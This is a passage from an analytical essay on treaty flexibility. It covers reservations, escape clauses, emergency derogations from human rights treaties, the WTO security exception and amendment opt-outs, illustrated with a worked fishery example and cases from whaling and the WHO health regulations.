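| Human rights | 41 | 32% | 56% | 5% |
| Security | 47 | 13% | 26% | 45% |

By these percentages, about 21 agreements in the sample had reservations, and about 13 of those concerned human rights. The researchers also rated 39 per cent of human rights agreements as somewhat or very vague, compared with 2 per cent of economic agreements.

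The table's last two columns contain their explanation. A distribution problem exists when several agreements are possible and the states strongly prefer different ones. A coordination problem exists when the states must all settle on exactly the same outcome or end up worse off than if they hadn't tried. An arms control treaty between superpowers has a severe coordination problem. If the text said only "reduce ballistic weapons", and one side cut deeply while the other cut a little, the side that cut deeply would have been better off with no treaty.

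By contrast, if one state bans child labour below age 18 and another only below 15, the stricter state would like the other to do more, but both still prefer the agreement to none. States that disagree about the standard can therefore use vague language or reservations to leave the disagreement unresolved without ruining the agreement. Human rights treaties combine serious disagreement with little need for an exact match more often than other treaties do. Once Koremenos and Hong controlled for these problems and the number of parties, the human rights category no longer had a noticeable effect of its own.

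This is a good explanation of why reservations are tolerable in some treaties and dangerous in others. It also shows that the ten-state example assumes every point of reduction helps. Suppose instead that the stock recovers only if the total cut reaches 140 points. The strict treaty then achieves nothing with its 120, the treaty with three reserving newcomers succeeds with 150, and the same treaty fails if two of the original members also reserve. Coffee agreements had a similar weakness, because exporters had to agree on an exact supply to keep the price up, and overselling by one of them could ruin the arrangement for all.

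The statistical result deserves more caution. Researchers had to judge whether each agreement involved a serious distribution or coordination problem, and someone who knows that a treaty attracted many reservations may be more likely to conclude that its members disagreed. Swaine warned that coding decisions like these can carry a scholar's own views into the data. He also criticised databases that mix two-state and multilateral treaties, as this one does. Two governments that dislike a clause can rewrite it, so the share of economic agreements with reservations may be tiny partly because many of them have only two parties. Controlling for the number of parties helps with that problem in the statistical model but doesn't change the raw percentages.

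Within human rights treaties, the more demanding provisions attract more reservations. Zvobgo, Sandholtz and Mulesky (2020), in *Reserving Rights*, recorded reservations to each paragraph of ten core treaties and found, as they expected, more reservations where a provision created a strong, precise duty that required a government to act at home. Both sides of the argument can use this result. Negotiators might have dropped the demanding paragraphs if reluctant states had been unable to exclude them. But reservations remove obligations where the treaty would have changed the most, so a text can look much more demanding than the promises states have actually made.

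### Do democracies reserve because they mean to comply?

*Qualified Ratification* (Neumayer, 2007) found that liberal democracies attached more reservations, declarations and other statements of interpretation, counted together, to six core human rights treaties than other countries did. This fits the view that reservations come mainly from countries that take the treaties seriously and need to fit them to their own laws, rather than the opposite view the paper tested, that they come mainly from the governments least committed to human rights.

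One explanation for this pattern is that a democratic government makes reservations because it expects its treaty promises to have consequences. Before it ratifies, its lawyers check the text against domestic law and exclude the clauses it cannot carry out. A dictatorship that plans to ignore the treaty can skip this work and ratify without reservations.

*Avoiding Obligation* (Hill 2016) gives a less flattering explanation, that governments enter reservations to human rights treaties simply to avoid obligations where they would matter. Whether an obligation would matter depends on how well domestic law already protects the right and how likely domestic courts are to enforce the treaty. If the law already protects the right, the treaty adds little, so a reservation gains the government little. If the courts are too weak to enforce the treaty, the government can break it without a reservation.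 Governments are most tempted to enter reservations when domestic law falls short of the treaty and the courts are able to enforce it. Since effective courts are common in liberal democracies, this can also explain why democracies enter more reservations.

Neumayer's result is therefore good evidence that reservations don't come mainly from governments that hold the treaties in contempt, but it cannot distinguish honest preparation from evasion. The Swiss declaration in the Belilos case shows how similar the two can be. It was open about the limits of Swiss law, but if it had been valid, it would have denied Belilos the hearing that the convention promised her.

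McKibben and Western (2018), in *‘Reserved Ratification’*, looked more closely at domestic politics. They assembled a dataset of reservations to human rights treaties registered with the United Nations and applied event history analysis, which estimates how likely an event is at each point in time, given that it has not yet happened. They argue that a president or prime minister who ratifies a treaty anticipates challenges at home and chooses the type of reservation that will prevent them. The choice depends on the government's existing policies and its relations with the legislature and the courts. This explains how a government can ratify a treaty that its own policies contradict. It also means that the number of reservations is a crude measure, because two governments with the same number may be protecting themselves against quite different things.

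Countries with Islamic law or common law attach reservations to treaties more often than civil-law countries do. In common law, judges' past decisions bind later courts.

A state's behavior after joining might help to show whether it made a reservation to prepare for a duty or to evade it. A government whose law was not ready should eventually change the law and withdraw the reservation, while one that wanted to avoid the duty should keep the reservation. Koremenos and Hong predict that states will withdraw reservations as new norms take hold, though their evidence for this is anecdotal.

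Some states do withdraw their reservations. Pakistan joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights with a reservation that denied the authority of the Human Rights Committee. Other governments objected to Pakistan's reservations to the covenant, and Australia said it hoped Pakistan would withdraw them. In June 2011 Amnesty International and the International Commission of Jurists publicly urged Pakistan to do so, and later that year it withdrew the reservation on the committee. Such pressure, from other states and from the treaties' own committees, often precedes a withdrawal. Withdrawals offer some reassurance that reservations don't permanently weaken a treaty, but they are little evidence of why a state made the reservation, because a government that gives way to its critics may never have planned to change its law.

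The state's motive may matter less to its treaty partners than Swaine's point about information. On either account, a reservation from a country with independent courts is fairly reliable evidence that the clause would have caused trouble there. Ratification without reservations by a country that lacks such courts is much less informative, because its government had little to fear from the text. Reservations therefore provide the best information about the states whose conduct is already easiest to observe, which makes that information less valuable than Swaine's argument suggests.

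### Why it matters which choice is the default

Swaine, Helfer and the statistical studies all treat a government as weighing benefits against drawbacks. Galbraith (2013) questions this in *Treaty Options*, which examines reservations and other provisions that let a state vary its commitment. She argues that the way a treaty frames the choice strongly affects what states choose, in ways that rational choice theory does not predict.

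Her clearest comparison concerns the International Court of Justice. Some treaties let the court hear disputes between the parties unless a state opts out, while others give it jurisdiction only over states that opt in. States are free to accept or refuse the court under both. Hyvarinen, in *Why legal form matters at international climate negotiations*, reports that 80 per cent of states continued to accept jurisdiction under the opt-out clauses, but only a small percentage accepted it under the opt-in clauses. The UN climate convention of 1992 has an opt-in clause, which only the Netherlands had used when Hyvarinen wrote.

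A rational government should decide whether it wants to be open to lawsuits and fill in the form accordingly, since the paperwork takes only a few minutes and a judgment of the court could affect its borders or its budget. If the default changes its answer, either the government had no firm view or something other than the value of the court influenced its choice. Galbraith draws on findings from behavioural economics that people tend to favour whatever option is presented as the status quo, and that they respond more to matters that someone has brought to their attention.

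A defender of rational choice could reply that negotiators may write opt-out clauses into treaties whose members are already friendly to the court, and opt-in clauses where they expect resistance. Opting out is also visible and may embarrass a government, while failing to opt in attracts no notice, so the two choices are not quite equivalent. And a foreign ministry with a small legal staff may reasonably leave alone a clause that seems unlikely to matter.

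Galbraith's comparison with optional protocols makes these replies less convincing. A protocol is a separate treaty, so joining one usually takes more work than accepting an opt-in clause in a treaty the state is already ratifying. Yet in human rights treaties, states generally join optional protocols at much higher rates than they accept opt-in clauses. If paperwork were the main obstacle, they should accept opt-in clauses more often. A likely reason is that a protocol has its own name and its own place on the government's agenda, while an opt-in clause is one line in a long text. Hyvarinen reports that the effect of framing appeared strong even after accounting for other possible factors.

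It is unclear how far findings about individuals apply to governments. Hyvarinen cites research in which judges granted parole far more often after a meal, but a ratification usually passes through several offices over months or years. That process might correct one official's bias, or it might strengthen the default, because the state can depart from it only if every office agrees. Galbraith calls for more research into which biases affect states and when.

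Her finding applies to the ten-state example because a reservation works like an opt-out, in that the full duty applies unless the state acts to exclude it. If inertia keeps most of the original members at 20 points, the newcomers' contributions are mostly a net gain. If the 80 per cent figure held here, about one in five of the first six would reserve, lowering the total by 12 points to 138. That is probably too optimistic for a fishing treaty. A cut in the catch costs money every season, whereas accepting a court's jurisdiction is no burden until somebody sues, and a fishing industry will remind its government that a reservation is available.

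Galbraith advises negotiators who want robust treaties to avoid opt-in clauses and use opt-out clauses or ordinary reservations instead, with optional protocols as a last resort. She also suggests that her findings may support agreements built from national pledges rather than a contract among the parties. Hyvarinen was less sure of this for climate change, where states' pledges had so far been inadequate.

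## When does an escape clause hold an agreement together?

A state that runs into unexpected trouble after joining a treaty needs an escape clause, since it is usually too late for a reservation. The clause can help the agreement survive a crisis, or it can give every member a routine excuse for not complying. Which of these happens depends largely on what a state must give up or prove before it may use the clause.

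### Setting a price on escape

*The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) models two countries that trade with each other. Each government cares about consumers, tariff revenue and the profits of its own firms. The weight it gives to the firms changes unpredictably, because an industry may suddenly face cheaper imports or gain political influence. Each government knows how much pressure it is under now, but not how much the other is under or how much either will face in future.

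In each period a government has three choices. It can keep its trade barriers low, as agreed. It can raise them under the escape clause and accept a penalty, k. Or it can raise them and refuse the penalty, after which the other country never cooperates again. At some penalty, K, a government would be indifferent between using the clause and leaving for good. If k is below K, governments comply while the pressure to raise barriers is mild, use the clause in a crisis and then return to the agreement. If k is above K, governments won't use the clause, and the first severe shock ends the agreement. If k is very low, the agreement survives, but governments escape so often that it achieves little.

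An invented example of two states that share a fishery illustrates this. Each gains 10 million dollars a year when the other limits its catch. Limiting its own catch costs it 4 million in an ordinary year, but 30 million in the one year in ten when a slump leaves its coastal towns with no other income. The discount factor is 0.85, so a gain next year is worth 85 per cent of the same gain now. At that rate, 1 million a year forever, starting next year, is worth about 5.7 million today.

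Without an escape clause, restraint costs each state an average of 6.6 million a year (nine-tenths of 4 plus one-tenth of 30). That leaves a gain of 3.4 million a year, and the future gains are worth about 19 million today. A state in a bad year can save 30 million by breaking the agreement, which is more than it would lose in future gains, so it breaks the agreement. Since either state may have a bad year, the agreement lasts only about five years on average, although both would be better off if it continued. It could survive without an escape clause only if the states were more patient, with a discount factor of about 0.9.

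An escape clause could let a state skip its restraint for a year if it pays its partner 10 million. In an ordinary year the state would not use the clause, because restraint costs it only 4 million. In a bad year it would pay 10 million instead of losing 30 million. Each state would then receive 10 million in value every year, as either restraint or money, and spend 4.6 million on average. Its gain would rise to 5.4 million a year, with a future value of about 31 million. A state in a bad year could still cheat and keep the 10 million, but it would lose that 31 million, so paying is the better choice.

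If using the escape clause costs nothing, a state saves 4 million by using it even in an ordinary year, and its partner has no right to punish it. Both states have this incentive, so neither restrains its fleet.

| Terms of escape | In an ordinary year | In a bad year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No escape | Each state complies | It breaks the deal | The agreement ends at the first shock |
| Free | Each state escapes | It escapes | Nobody complies |
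| 10 million, paid to the partner | Each state complies | It pays | The agreement lasts, worth 5.4 million a year to each |
| 10 million, lost to both | Each state complies | It pays | The agreement lasts, worth 4.4 million a year to each |
| 25 million, lost to both | Each state complies | It breaks the deal | The agreement ends at the first shock |

The last two rows are closer to Rosendorff and Milner's own model, in which the escaping state pays a penalty that does not benefit its partner. If the partner receives the money, any price between 4 and 30 million keeps this agreement going, because over time each state gets back about as much as it pays. If nobody receives it, a state in a bad year will refuse to pay more than about 19.5 million. Compensation therefore gives negotiators more room for error in setting the price, and it gives the partner a reason to notice a missed payment.

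Charging states to use an escape clause also separates real emergencies from convenient excuses without an inquiry. A state will pay 10 million only if restraint would cost it more than that, so nobody has to examine the accounts of the coastal towns. The payment still has to be confirmed, which Rosendorff and Milner see as the main job of an international institution. It tells members which states have paid and leaves any punishment to them.

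Of the prices that keep the agreement going, 10 million is the most sensible because it equals the harm to the partner. At 5 million, a state would escape in a mildly bad year, saving itself 7 million but costing its partner 10 million. At 20 million, it would keep complying even when compliance cost it 15 million, although its partner would happily release it for 12 million. Lawyers use the term "efficient breach" for one that leaves everyone better off after compensation. But Pelc and Urpelainen (2015) point out in *When do international economic agreements allow countries to pay to breach?* that institutions vary widely in how far they tolerate such breaches. In some, compensation makes a violation permissible, while in others it is at most a stopgap until the state complies.

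Using an escape clause can also mean giving up later chances to use it. Bagwell and Staiger (2005), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, studied governments that know their own political pressures but cannot see each other's. They found that limiting repeated use of the clause can make such governments better off. In the fishery, a state that used up its escape to save 4 million might have none left when restraint cost 30 million. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules have such a limit: after removing an emergency trade barrier, a country must normally wait at least two years before protecting the same product again. But a second real shock during the waiting period can still break the agreement.

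Rosendorff and Milner also claim that escape clauses make agreements easier to reach. The political scientist James Fearon had argued that states bargain harder over a deal that will last, because its terms will bind them for longer. A state that can escape later has less reason to bargain hard over every term now. The claim is plausible, but their model does little to support it, because its two countries are identical and so want the same penalty for using the escape clause. In reality, a government that industries can easily capture would want a lower penalty than one that can resist them. States may then argue over the escape clause instead of the tariff, and Rosendorff and Milner themselves observe that much trade bargaining is about exceptions.

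### How trade rules replaced payment with proof

Article XIX of GATT, the escape clause for imports that harm domestic producers, at first appears to follow this model. A country that invoked it owed its trading partners compensation. If it offered none, they could withdraw concessions of equivalent value.

Countries found Article XIX's compensation requirement burdensome and turned to antidumping rules, which require no compensation. These rules allow extra duties on goods that foreign companies sell below what the importing country considers a fair price. Countries invoked Article XIX only 150 times between 1950 and 1994, but used antidumping rules more than 2,000 times from 1970 onwards. The same thing happened inside the United States, where petitions under the domestic escape clause never averaged more than 11 a year, while complaints about dumping and foreign subsidies reached an average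 of 92 a year in the early 1980s.

The "voluntary" export limits that importing countries negotiated outside the rules also fit the pattern. An exporter that sold fewer cars could charge more for each one, which indirectly gave it some compensation. Under a tariff, that money would have gone to the importing government. Exporting countries often accepted these limits because the likely alternative was an antidumping duty.

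This is reasonable evidence that the penalty for using an escape clause affects how often states use it. It is weaker evidence that governments set the penalty well, since for decades they kept one heavy enough to push them to other methods. The counts also cannot show whether Article XIX allowed deeper tariff cuts. Rosendorff and Milner treat the reforms of the Uruguay Round, the trade negotiations that created the WTO, as a rational correction. Members banned voluntary export limits and gave up the right to retaliate during the first three years of an escape. But giving up retaliation also removed much of the penalty on which the model relies.

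Helfer describes research by the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc, who found that compensation and retaliation under Article XIX had declined until they played only a trivial role. In Pelc's account, "appeals to exception" replaced them. A state making such an appeal must show that its circumstances meet stated criteria, and other members can challenge its claim before the WTO's dispute settlement body.

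In the fishery, requiring proof of a bad year can work as well as requiring payment. If a tribunal could always recognise a bad year and allowed escape only then, each state would receive 10 million in nine years out of ten and spend 4 million in nine years out of ten, so the average gain would again be 5.4 million. But proof is harder to arrange than a payment, which requires only a receipt. The states would need a competent judge whom both sides trust, and a ruling before the damage is done.

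The American steel tariffs of 2002 show the harm delay can do. The United States imposed emergency tariffs of up to 30 per cent in March of that year, other WTO members challenged them, and the WTO ruled against them in November 2003. President George W. Bush lifted them the next month. The WTO's dispute system did end the tariffs, but by then the American steel industry had been protected for more than a year and a half, and exporters received no compensation for lost sales.

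Temporary escapes like this one differ from the general exceptions in GATT's Article XX, which cover aims such as protecting health. A country usually relies on Article XX as a defence after another member has sued it, and an exception that meets the conditions can last indefinitely. Pelc (2016), in *The Evolving Design of Flexibility*, gives the example of a ban on toys containing lead paint. Countries can invoke the temporary escapes before anyone complains, and they use them far more often.

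Currency agreements are a rougher test of what happens when escape becomes too difficult. The Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates, set up after the Second World War, let a country devalue its currency in a "fundamental disequilibrium", which was so vague that countries used it often. Europe's later Exchange Rate Mechanism became stricter about rate changes as its members moved towards a single currency, and Britain and Italy left it in 1992. Rosendorff and Milner see this as the predicted trade-off between rigidity and stability, though both countries left during a currency crisis and could have had other reasons.

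They also note that arms control treaties often let a party withdraw but hardly ever let it suspend an obligation and return. They attribute this to lobbies and voters putting less unexpected pressure on governments over weapons than over trade. A simpler explanation may be that a temporary suspension could do permanent harm. A country can lower a tariff again after three years, but it would keep what it learned from three years of weapons tests.

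### Suspending human rights in an emergency

A human rights treaty cannot easily require a state that uses an escape clause to compensate its partners or face retaliation. If a government suspends the right of assembly, its treaty partners lose nothing that it could repay, and they don't want to retaliate by suspending the same right in their own countries. Drafters instead relied on setting conditions for using the clause and making its use public.

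Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights allows derogation only when a government has officially proclaimed an emergency that threatens the life of the nation. The government may restrict rights only as far as the situation strictly requires, and it may never suspend certain rights, including freedom from torture and slavery. It must also tell the UN Secretary-General which rights it has suspended, why, and when the measures will end. The Secretary-General passes this notice on to the other parties, and the Human Rights Committee can review it. During the drafting in 1947, the United Kingdom argued that an express clause would restrain governments, because general international law might otherwise free them from all their treaty duties in wartime.

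Many lawyers feared that governments would use the clause as cover for repression. *Emergency and Escape* (2011), by Hafner-Burton, Helfer and Fariss, collected derogations from the covenant and from the European and American human rights conventions to find out who uses it. They found 586, filed by 33 states. Peru filed 264 of them, largely because its constitution limits a state of emergency to 60 days and it reported each renewal separately. The researchers therefore recorded whether a state had derogated at all in a given year, rather than how many times. Between 1977 and 2007, treaty members spent a combined 1,193 years under emergency conditions and derogated in only about 20 per cent of them.

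Stable democracies and countries whose courts could review the executive's actions were the most likely to derogate. In the researchers' full statistical model, each of these features at least roughly doubled the odds. The researchers argue that derogating helps a government gain time with voters and courts at home. By announcing that it will restrict assembly in one region for twelve months, the government tells them that the measure is lawful and temporary. They can then hold the government to those limits, since anyone can check whether the restrictions have spread to another region or lasted longer than twelve months.

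On this account, a government that derogates does face a penalty, which its own public imposes. A ruler who fears neither elections nor courts has little reason to derogate, because he can break the treaty without giving notice. Hill similarly argues that governments use reservations to seek formal relief from an obligation when a court might otherwise enforce it.

The details suggest that courts matter more than voters. Where no court could review the executive, stable democracies were no more likely to derogate than all other states, which ranged from new democracies to autocracies. Stable democracies with such a court were the most likely to derogate, followed by other states with one. But the measure of courts is crude, because it records only whether a court had the power to review the executive, not whether it was willing to use that power.

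The content of governments' notices also fits the theory. Among states that derogated, stable democracies were more likely to say which rights they had suspended and for how long, and states with reviewing courts were more likely to give a time limit. Other possible explanations had less support. Neither membership of many human rights treaties nor dependence on aid from, or trade with, the United States and the European Union made a clear difference.

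Long derogations are harder to explain, because voters and judges should eventually stop believing that the measures are temporary. Five countries with stable democratic institutions and courts that could review the measures derogated for at least five years in a row: Colombia, Israel, Turkey, Venezuela and the United Kingdom. Severe political violence explains much of this. Some of the measures also affected people who could not vote the government out. After the attacks of September 2001, the United Kingdom suspended protections against detention for foreigners only, and both its highest court and the European Court of Human Rights later held the derogation invalid. Hafner-Burton and colleagues accept that their theory does not explain every case.

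Neumayer (2013), in *Do governments mean business when they derogate?*, examined whether states respect the limits of the clause by comparing rights violations during derogations from the covenant with violations at other times, in a worldwide sample from 1981 to 2008.

| Type of government | Rights that the covenant lets a state suspend | Rights that it never lets a state suspend |
|---|---|---|
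| Autocracies | More violations | More violations |
| Governments between autocracy and democracy | More violations of some rights | More violations of some rights |
| Democracies | No statistically significant change | No statistically significant change |

Derogations are meant to restrict rights, but many are narrow, which may explain the lack of change in democracies. If a government detains a few foreign suspects without trial, a national rating of its human rights record may hardly move. In autocracies, derogation may not have caused the additional abuse, since an uprising or a coup could lead a government both to file a notice and to imprison its opponents. But the result does show that the list of protected rights failed to restrain these governments when it was most needed. As Helfer remarks, derogation clauses seem to matter least in such countries.

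The COVID-19 pandemic was an unusual test, because almost every country faced the same emergency at about the same time. *Pandemic Pass?* finds that the countries that derogated were not mainly the stable democracies that the earlier research would suggest. It counts 18 derogations from the covenant by Guatemala and 17 by Peru, but only two by Moldova. As with Peru's earlier total, the highest counts probably reflect repeated renewals more than separate decisions to derogate.

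One possible reason for the difference is that the emergency was global. In an ordinary national emergency, a government has to convince its own judges that the danger is real. In 2020 the World Health Organization had already declared an emergency, and a government could point to similar restrictions in dozens of other countries. That made a derogation less useful as a signal at home. The pandemic therefore limits the scope of the theory of Hafner-Burton and colleagues, but does not refute it for wars and uprisings. Earlier research had not settled the separate question of whether derogations made abuse more likely, according to *Derogations, Democratic Backsliding, and International Human Rights During the COVID-19 Pandemic*.

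### When a state judges its own excuse

GATT's security exception, Article XXI, requires neither payment nor an announced end date. It lets a member take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in three situations. The action must relate to nuclear materials, relate to arms and military supplies, or take place in time of war or another emergency in international relations. A member may also withhold information whose disclosure it considers harmful to its security, and may carry out its duties under the UN Charter to maintain peace. The words "which it considers" are what make the exception self-judging, at least in part. (The AI convention that states have signed goes further and does not require them to apply it to activities that protect national security.)

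In the fishery, cooperation collapsed at once when states could escape without penalty. The GATT's security exception, Article XXI, has been in force since the 1940s, and for most of that time it did not have the same effect. In *The Twin GATT Exceptions*, Pelc (2016) asks why such a broad exception, which states could apparently invoke without penalty, had not brought down the trade system. He argues in *The Great Recession and Beyond* (2016) that states tended to neglect loose exceptions instead of abusing them. They avoided the security exception even when this meant that a panel might find them in breach, and preferred clauses with conditions to meet.

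Paperwork is useful because it makes an excuse believable. A country that has documented the injury to its steel industry can tell its partners why it raised a tariff and what would make it lower the tariff again. If it cites only its security, its partners learn very little and are encouraged to do the same. In the model's terms, using Article XXI always carried some penalty, but the penalty was informal and depended on each large trading country valuing the others' restraint more than its own freedom to use the clause.

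States occasionally used the exception. In 1975 Sweden limited imports of certain footwear, arguing that it would need its own shoe factories in a war. Other members doubted that the limits were about security. *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* (2024) reviews episodes from 1949 onwards and concludes that neither the members' practice nor the rulings treat Article XXI as entirely self-judging. Still, no WTO panel ruled on the article's meaning until 2019.

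That case began when Russia restricted the passage of Ukrainian goods across its territory to Kazakhstan and other countries. Ukraine complained, and Russia answered that the panel could not review a measure taken for its security. The United States, a third party in the case, also argued that such a claim was beyond review. The panel disagreed. It read "which it considers" as letting a state judge what action is necessary, but not whether one of the three listed situations exists, because the list would serve no purpose if a state could decide that too.

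| Question | Who decides, according to the 2019 panel |
|---|---|
| Was there a war or another emergency in international relations? | The panel, on the facts |
| Did the state act during it? | The panel, on the facts |
| What are the state's essential security interests? | The state, in good faith |
| Was the action necessary to protect them? | The state, unless the action has no plausible link to those interests |

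Russia still won the case. The panel found that Russia's relations with Ukraine had been in a state of emergency since 2014 and that the restrictions were plausibly connected to that emergency. The test is lenient, but a government can fail it. In 2020 another panel applied it to Saudi Arabia, which had cut its ties with Qatar. That panel accepted that there was an emergency, but saw no plausible link between Saudi security and the failure to prosecute a company pirating Qatari sports broadcasts.

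In December 2022, World Trade Organization panels ruled against the tariffs that the United States had imposed on steel and aluminium in 2018. The United States had argued that imports weakened industries its defence relied on. The panels, in cases brought by China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey, held that a worldwide surplus of metal was not an emergency in international relations, so the security exception did not cover the tariffs. The American government rejected the rulings. It maintains that each country decides for itself whether the exception applies, including whether there is an emergency, and that a panel can only record that a member has invoked it. Administrations of both parties have taken this view.

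The United States then appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States has blocked the appointment of its judges. The body still has no members in 2026. An appeal prevents a panel report from becoming binding, so the dispute stopped there. Other countries have set up a temporary arrangement for appeals among themselves, but it does not bind the United States. In 2025 the United States doubled its steel and aluminium tariffs to 50 per cent for most countries. Panels have rejected the fully self-judging reading, but a member can still act as though that reading were law by appealing any ruling against it, because the Appellate Body cannot hear the appeal.

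Several trading partners had answered the 2018 American tariffs with their own duties, treating the tariffs as an ordinary use of the escape clause, for which they were owed compensation. In 2023 a panel ruled that China's duties were unlawful because the United States had not invoked the clause. China appealed that ruling as well. The legal position is awkward because a country exposes itself to lawful retaliation if it admits it is protecting an industry, but not if it claims to be protecting its security, at least until it loses a case.

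Some trade lawyers would remove this advantage. Whenever a member relied on the security exception, they would let the affected countries withdraw concessions of equal value without first proving a breach. This might make a government reconsider if it wanted to protect a steel industry, but one that believed it was in danger would probably accept the loss of concessions and keep its measures. The reform would not restrain a country at war. Pelc doubts that any legal drafting can do much about conduct in a true emergency, and thinks it more realistic to aim to stop crisis measures from outlasting the crisis.

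## What happens when states can refuse later changes to a treaty?

Opt-outs, unlike escape clauses, mostly concern rules that a treaty's members adopt after a state has joined. Treaties that depend on science or technology need a way to add such rules because their original numbers and lists go out of date. The Stockholm Convention of 2001 began with 12 persistent pollutants, and its members have since added at least 20. Governments had amended the 1974 convention on safety at sea 58 times by 2021. A limit on the computing used to train AI models would also go out of date.

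### Three ways to change a rule

Under the traditional method, a change binds only the states that ratify it. Under a second method, it binds every party that doesn't object by a deadline. Under a third, a change adopted by majority vote binds every party, including those that voted against it.

Suppose the ten fishing states would each catch 100 tonnes without a treaty, and the treaty limits each to 80. A new survey finds that the stock can support a total catch of only 600 tonnes, so the limit should fall to 60 tonnes each.

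| How the new limit binds | What the states do | Total catch, in tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Only if a state ratifies | Four ratify in the first year, six stay at 80 | 720 |
| Unless a state objects | Eight accept, two object and stay at 80 | 640 |
| By majority decision | Nine comply, one leaves and lands 100 | 640 |

Each state that objects adds 20 tonnes to the catch, but each state that leaves the treaty adds 40, because it drops the old limit as well as the new one. In this example, majority decisions lead to a smaller catch than opt-outs only if the number of states that leave is less than half the number that would have objected.

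Bélanger and Morin (2023), in *Treaty amendment procedures*, surveyed 691 multilateral environmental treaties signed between 1857 and 2015 and found that 335 (48.5 per cent) contained provisions on amendment. The rest rely on the Vienna Convention's default rules, under which an amendment never binds a state that has not accepted it. The share of new treaties with amendment procedures rose from about a third until the end of the 1960s to almost 70 per cent by the early 2000s.

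The survey found 491 procedures in those 335 treaties, including 163 for annexes, where negotiators usually put lists of species or chemicals. Bélanger and Morin sorted them into four families, which they call hard veto, soft veto, soft majority and hard majority. Most procedures let any party block the adoption of a change, and this has hardly changed in recent decades. Procedures without a veto often let a reluctant minority opt out. Majority decisions that bind the losing side are therefore unusual.

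Treaties with an amendment procedure were amended 1.42 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for those without one. The procedure probably explains only part of the difference, since negotiators have more reason to include one when they expect to amend the treaty. Treaties whose members differ greatly in economic size were less likely to have a procedure. Bélanger and Morin infer that powerful states would rather renegotiate, using their full bargaining power, than accept rules that others could change without their consent.

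Opt-outs can leave the members of one treaty with quite different obligations. The Stockholm Convention normally binds a party to a newly listed substance unless it objects within a year, but a state may declare when it joins that it will be bound only by the listings it ratifies. Australia, India and China all made this declaration. When Bélanger and Morin wrote, Australia had accepted none of 20 added substances, India had accepted eight and China 11. This fits Galbraith's finding that states accept less when they have to opt in, although these states chose that default themselves.

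### Whaling: objection, research permits and exit

The 1946 whaling convention keeps its catch limits in a Schedule, which the International Whaling Commission can amend by three-quarters of the votes cast. A change takes effect 90 days after the commission notifies governments of it, unless one of them objects. An objection delays the change for everybody by another 90 days, so that other governments can object too and no whaling state has to stop while a rival carries on. The change then binds every government that has not objected.

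In July 1982 the commission voted by 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. Any state may join the commission, and much of the majority came from countries with no whaling industry. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected. Peru soon withdrew its objection, but the other three were among the main whaling nations, and their objections meant that the moratorium did not bind them at first.

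Norway has kept its objection. It stopped commercial whaling after the 1987 season, resumed in 1993 and has since set its own limits. It remains a member of the commission and reports its catches there.

Japan gave up its objection under pressure from the United States, which had a law to cut fishing rights in American waters for any country that undermined whale conservation. Japan ended commercial whaling by 1988, but lost those fishing rights anyway because the United States reserved the fish for its own fleet. The convention also lets governments issue permits to kill whales for research, and Japan began a large programme under this provision in 1987. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme was not for the purposes of scientific research. Japan started a revised programme, and in 2018 it asked the commission to allow some commercial whaling again.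 The commission refused by 41 votes to 27. Japan left the convention on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling the next day.

Iceland voted against the moratorium on commercial whaling, but its parliament decided by a single vote not to object. Once the deadline for objections had passed, Iceland could lawfully regain the right to opt out only by leaving the whaling commission and rejoining. It left in 1992 and returned in 2002 with a reservation to the moratorium. The commission accepted the reservation by one vote, over the protests of many members, and Iceland resumed commercial whaling in 2006. The reservation put Iceland in much the same position as Norway, which had only needed to send a letter of objection in 1982.

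Japan remained in the treaty for three decades after surrendering its objection, probably because research permits served as a substitute. So although Norway used its right to object and stayed, while Japan eventually left, the two cases do not establish that this right keeps states in a treaty. Japan's exit may also have helped conservation in some ways. Its last research programmes planned to take about 640 whales a year, roughly half of them in the Antarctic. After leaving, it hunted only in its own waters, and its commercial limit for 2020 was 383.

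### Health: silence as consent

The World Health Organization (WHO) applies the silence rule to far more states. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Health Regulations Amendments*, a WHO convention binds a member only after that member signs and ratifies it, whereas regulations and their amendments bind all parties after a notice period, except those that reject them. The International Health Regulations, last rewritten in 2005, require states to detect and report outbreaks that could spread across borders.

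A state can also refuse part of an amendment, which counts as a reservation. Other states then have three months to object. If a third of them do and the reserving state does not withdraw the reservation, the World Health Assembly, WHO's annual meeting of members, can reject it by majority vote as incompatible with the regulations' purpose. Nobody can overrule a state that refuses an amendment in full, so a government that dislikes one article has some reason to refuse the whole package.

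In January 2022, after the COVID-19 pandemic had exposed weaknesses in the regulations, the United States proposed a broad set of amendments. That year the Assembly could agree only on shorter deadlines for future changes. Amendments would take effect 12 months after notice instead of 24, and states would have 10 months instead of 18 to refuse them.

The Assembly adopted a larger package by consensus on 1 June 2024. It created a higher alert level called a "pandemic emergency", a committee to help states carry out the regulations and a mechanism to coordinate funding. WHO notified governments on 19 September, which gave them until 19 July 2025 to refuse. The United States, which had elected a new president in the meantime, rejected the package on 18 July.

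The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) objected that the amendments expanded WHO's authority, used vague terms and interfered with the country's right to make its own health policy. It also claimed that WHO would gain the power to order lockdowns. FactCheck.org's *RFK Jr., HHS Wrong About WHO Power Under Updated Global Health Regulations* (2025) reports that experts said the lockdown claim was untrue. In an emergency, WHO issues recommendations, which governments may decline to follow.

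Ten other states rejected the amendments, although the Assembly had adopted them by consensus. The rejections by Argentina, Israel and Italy, like the American one, seem to have been political. The other seven governments explained that they needed their parliaments' approval first. The Austrian Parliament describes Austria's rejection as a protective objection, which prevents the amendments from binding the country while the objection stands, and notes that it has no deadline for voting on them. The shorter period for refusal thus sped up the amendments for most states, but it also led some governments that were willing to accept them to reject them provisionally.

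When the package took effect on 19 September 2025, WHO counted 182 of 196 parties as bound by it. *Update from the World Health Organization*, by Shideed and Barragán Montes, describes the situation after Palestine joined that December and Germany was no longer listed as refusing the package.

| Amendments in force | Parties | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| 2014, 2022 and 2024 | 184 | All the rest |
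| 2014 and 2022 | 9 | Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, Czech Republic, Israel, Italy, the Philippines, United States |
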